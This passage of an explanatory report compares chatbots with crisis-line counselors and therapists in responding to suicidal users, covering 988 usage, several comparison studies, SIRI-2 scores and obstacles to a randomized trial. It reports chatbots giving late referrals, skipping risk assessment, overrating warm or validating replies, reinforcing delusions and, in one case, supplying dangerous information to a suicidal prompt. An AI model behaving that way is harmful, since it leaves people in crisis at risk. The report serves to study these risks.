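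Researchers know much less about how people fare after an unwanted police visit. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 callers but excluded everyone who needed emergency services, so the 98% who said the call helped do not include the callers with the most reason to disagree. Fear of such a visit can also keep people from calling, and many respondents in a survey mentioned by Scientific American worried about forced hospitalization.

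### How few people call

*Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 1.6% of Americans, or about 5.4 million people, contacted 988 in 2024. The lifeline received eight million contacts that year, and because the exact number of repeat contacts is unknown, the estimate assumes an average of 1.5 per person.

In the same year, about 14.3 million American adults and 2.6 million adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide. Even if everyone who contacted 988 had been in this group, the line would have reached less than a third of it. The true share must be lower, because people also contact 988 about drug use, loneliness or a friend they are worried about.

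More people say they would call a crisis line than actually call one. In a survey reported in RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, 62% of adults said they would be likely to call a crisis line if they were seeking help for suicidal thoughts. More said they would be likely to turn to a mental-health professional in person (78%) or to family and friends (72%). Respondents were imagining a crisis, and someone in one may find it harder to call.

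In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of American adults under 50, far more respondents named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. If chatbots became better at persuading users to contact 988, crisis lines would need more counselors. If a fifth of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week live in the United States, and one in ten of them contacted 988, the line would receive about 117,000 more contacts a month, an increase of about a sixth over the current 700,000 or so. Many of these people would probably text, the service with the longest waits.

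## Direct comparisons of chatbots and human helpers

The number of extra counselors crisis lines would need depends partly on how much of the counselors' work a chatbot could do. A few studies have compared chatbots and people on the same task. Most used models from 2024 or earlier, which companies have since replaced.

### Therapists and chatbots in the same scenarios

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) examined how 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots, in their May 2024 versions, replied by text to two fictional clients. One client was caught between a girlfriend and his family. The other described depression and social anxiety, then disclosed suicidal thoughts. Therapists and chatbots received the same five or six messages from each client, whatever they replied.

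Two members of the team counted the techniques in each set of replies. The therapists asked the client to say more an average of 6.6 times, and the chatbots did so 3.4 times. The chatbots made an average of 7.4 suggestions, compared with the therapists' 3.0, and wrote more than three times as many words.

The therapists then read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot was which. They often praised the chatbots' empathy but found three faults in the crisis scenario. The first was late or missing referrals. Of all seven chatbots, only three gave a specific phone number, and two of those, Claude and a Character.ai character, gave it later than they could have. Gemini recommended 988 as soon as the client disclosed suicidal thoughts.

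The chatbots were also too tentative in the crisis, offering phrases like "please don't do that", although they had readily told the first client how to handle his family. Therapists said they leave ordinary decisions to the client but take charge when a life is at risk. One would have told the client to go to the emergency room or asked permission to call 911. Another would have stayed on the phone until the client reached help.

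The third fault was that the chatbots did not properly assess risk by asking about intent, a plan and access to means. A chatbot that skips these questions has little basis for deciding whether to give someone a helpline number or tell them to call an ambulance.

The therapists judged the chatbots, but nobody rated the quality of the therapists' own replies. The study therefore shows how the two groups differ and what therapists dislike about chatbots, but not how often therapists would make the same mistakes. Trained crisis-line counselors also often fail to ask about past suicide attempts or current plans.

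The findings on referrals are now out of date, at least for direct disclosures. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues found a referral in almost every first reply, and about three-quarters of those replies also asked whether the user was safe. That question is only the start of a risk assessment. Scholich and colleagues published their clients' messages and encouraged others to try them on new models, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with both therapists and 2026 models.

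### Recognizing a good reply

The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, or SIRI-2, tests whether someone can tell a good reply from a bad one. It has 24 remarks by a distressed client, each followed by two possible replies from a helper. The person taking the test rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance from the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts:

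score = sum of |own rating − experts' average rating| over all 48 replies

Lower scores are better. A score of 48 means that the ratings were one point away from the experts' on average.

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots' scores on the test with scores that other researchers had published for people since 1997. The researchers tested the chatbots in the summer of 2024. A 2026 study repeated the test with nine models under several sets of instructions, and its data are in MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*.

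| Who took the test | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4, best result in the 2026 study | 19.5 |
| Expert panel's own baseline | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 36.7 |
| American master's-level counselors, after training | 41.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 2024 | 45.7 |
| Experienced Belgian crisis-line volunteers | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 54.5 |
| American master's-level counselors, before training | 54.7 |
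| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, worst result in the 2026 study | 84.0 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already closer to the experts than newly trained counselors were. Claude Opus 4 scored better than the panel's baseline, so the test can no longer distinguish among the best models. Even this rerun is becoming dated, because its newest models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025.

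More detailed instructions improved the models' average score from 50.2 to 41.0 (lower is better), almost as much as training improved the score of a group of British health workers, from 56.8 to 46.4. A company could therefore make its model look like a trained or an untrained helper by choosing how detailed the test's instructions are.

All nine models overrated replies that the experts considered inappropriate. According to Zuromski and colleagues, models consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating. In 2024, ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies more favorably than the experts did. If a chatbot's own replies show the same bias, it may comfort a suicidal user without finding out how much danger they are in. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study noticed much the same problem.

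But McBain and colleagues point out that a good judge of replies may not be a good helper. A person taking the test is given both replies, while a counselor has to think of one, see how the caller reacts and try again. The test is also decades old, so parts of it may be in the models' training data. The human scores come from studies done years apart in several countries, so small differences between groups are unreliable.

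Models have also done well at rating a writer's risk of suicide. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* compared five clinicians' ratings of invented journal entries with those of a group of older GPT models. The models' combined answer matched the clinicians' exact risk level 65.6% of the time and their decision on whether to intervene 92% of the time. Because the clinicians' ratings were the answer key, the study could not show whether the models were more accurate than the clinicians.

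With a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, the models would still produce many false alarms in a general-purpose chatbot. If 0.15% of users were at risk, only about 1.5% of flagged users would actually be at risk.

### Therapists and models on the same prompts

A Stanford-led team that included Jared Moore, who later led the study of 19 users' chat logs, compared therapists and models more directly in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behavior. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while none of the models (GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama) reached 80% overall.

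The models performed poorly even with detailed instructions based on clinical guidelines. They responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but even GPT-4o responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy or support averaged about 50% across all symptoms.

GPT-4o judged the models' replies by answering a yes-or-no question about each one. To check this method, two team members, one of them a mental-health practitioner, classified 100 replies, and their agreement was almost perfect. The questions made the scoring consistent but narrow. One of the suicide prompts mentioned a recent setback and then asked for information that could be dangerous. A reply that supplied the information failed even if it also urged the user to see a professional, as one of GPT-4o's did.

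The gap between therapists and models is large, but the 93% covers all five symptoms, so it does not show how much better therapists are with suicidal clients. Two prompts are also too few to represent the many ways people hint at suicide. Moore, Grabb and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that they chose not to call it a benchmark, because therapy involves far more than the behavior they tested. They note that psychiatrists in training must interview patients under observation as well as pass a written exam.

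Larger models did no better than smaller ones of the same generation, and the team argued that further scaling might not solve the problem. But GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did much better than the older Llama 2, which the team took as a sign that some safety practices were improving models over time. Transluce also found improvement in 2026, when it tested older and newer models with the same simulated users and the newer ones reinforced delusions much less often. Transluce did not test therapists, so it is unclear how much of the gap between chatbots and therapists remains.

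### Why the results cannot be set side by side

Nepal and colleagues found a referral in 99.7% of chatbots' first replies, and almost 98% of the callers to 988 whom Gould and colleagues interviewed said the call had helped. The first percentage measures how often chatbots made a referral in reply to scripted messages, while the second measures how many real people remembered a call as helpful about two weeks later. The referral rate doesn't show how often chatbots help, since a referral may not help the person who receives it, and a counselor can help a caller without making one.

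Even studies of real chatbot users often measure something different from crisis-line research. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians reviewed 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a therapy chatbot, and found no case of suicide risk in which the app had failed to provide crisis resources. That is better evidence than a simulation, but it does not show whether users contacted those resources or felt safer. Other researchers ask people to rate written answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions* (2025), models' answers to real questions were rated about as highly as therapists' answers, but the researchers did not know whether those ratings would carry over to real care.

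The testers can also differ from the people they stand in for. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played clients and labeled the replies of one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The model became less likely to invite the clients to keep talking as they disclosed more risk factors. A clinician can recognize that as poor practice, but someone in crisis may feel rejected or barely notice. The researchers say their results cannot show how such a conversation would affect an individual.

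Asking chatbot users and callers the same questions would only partly solve the problem of comparing them, because the two groups differ from the start. Callers have accepted that a person will hear about their crisis, whereas many chatbot users are trying to avoid that, and some are not in crisis.

Comparing how many chatbot users and callers to counselors feel better can mislead if one group is in more severe distress. Suppose that chatbots and counselors each give relief to 70% of people in milder distress and 40% of people in severe distress. If 20% of chatbot users and 60% of callers are in severe distress, 64% of the chatbot users will feel better, compared with 52% of the callers. The chatbots would seem better only because a smaller share of their users were severely distressed. Researchers can adjust for severity if they measure it well, but it is harder to adjust for shame, fear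 of the police or having nobody at home.

### What a randomized trial would have to overcome

Random assignment would deal with those differences by making the two groups alike on average before anyone got help. But no published trial appears to have randomly assigned suicidal people to a chatbot or a human helper and compared how they fared. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how general-purpose or companion chatbots affect suicide risk among young people.

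Some purpose-built therapy chatbots, which their review left out, have been tested in randomized trials. The best known is the 2025 trial of Therabot by Heinz and colleagues, which compared the chatbot with a waiting list and so cannot show whether it works as well as a person. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the results do not apply to an app that nobody monitors.

Such trials are still uncommon. A 2025 review cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) found that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models had been rigorously tested for effectiveness. Trials of mental-health treatments also often exclude people who are actively suicidal. This protects them from unproven treatments, but it means that a good result for depression or anxiety is little evidence of how a treatment would work in a suicidal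 crisis.

The main ethical obstacle to a trial is that some participants would get a chatbot when they could have had a person. Researchers could justify this only if they were truly unsure which was better, and they would still have to watch for danger. If staff contacted everyone whose messages looked alarming, many people in the chatbot group would get human help at the worst point of their crisis. This would make the trial safer but less able to show how people in crisis fare with only a chatbot. It is also unclear who would be liable if a participant died.

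A trial that measured suicidal behavior would have to be large. If 5% of people who talked to a counselor showed such behavior within six months, researchers would need about 8,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% among people who used a chatbot. To detect an increase in deaths from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 in each group. Researchers could use a smaller trial to compare changes in distress or suicidal thoughts, but both can improve for a few hours without the person being any safer the following week.

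Participants would know whether they were talking to a person, which could affect how they rated the help. Those assigned to a counselor could also use ChatGPT on their own phones. Models change so quickly that a company might withdraw one before researchers had finished following up its users. ChatGPT's default model, for example, went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Instant in the nine months to May 2026.

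The people most important to study may be the least likely to take part in a trial. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they do not want another person to know is unlikely to join a study that might assign them to a counselor. A trial limited to people who would accept either kind of help could show which works better for them, but not what to do for someone who will talk only to a chatbot.

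A crisis text line could run a more acceptable trial while people wait for a counselor. It could randomly offer some of them a chatbot and send the others the usual holding message, while keeping everyone in the queue for a counselor. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group were still there when the counselor arrived and how they were doing a few days later. The trial would show whether a chatbot helps people wait for a counselor, but not whether it could replace one.
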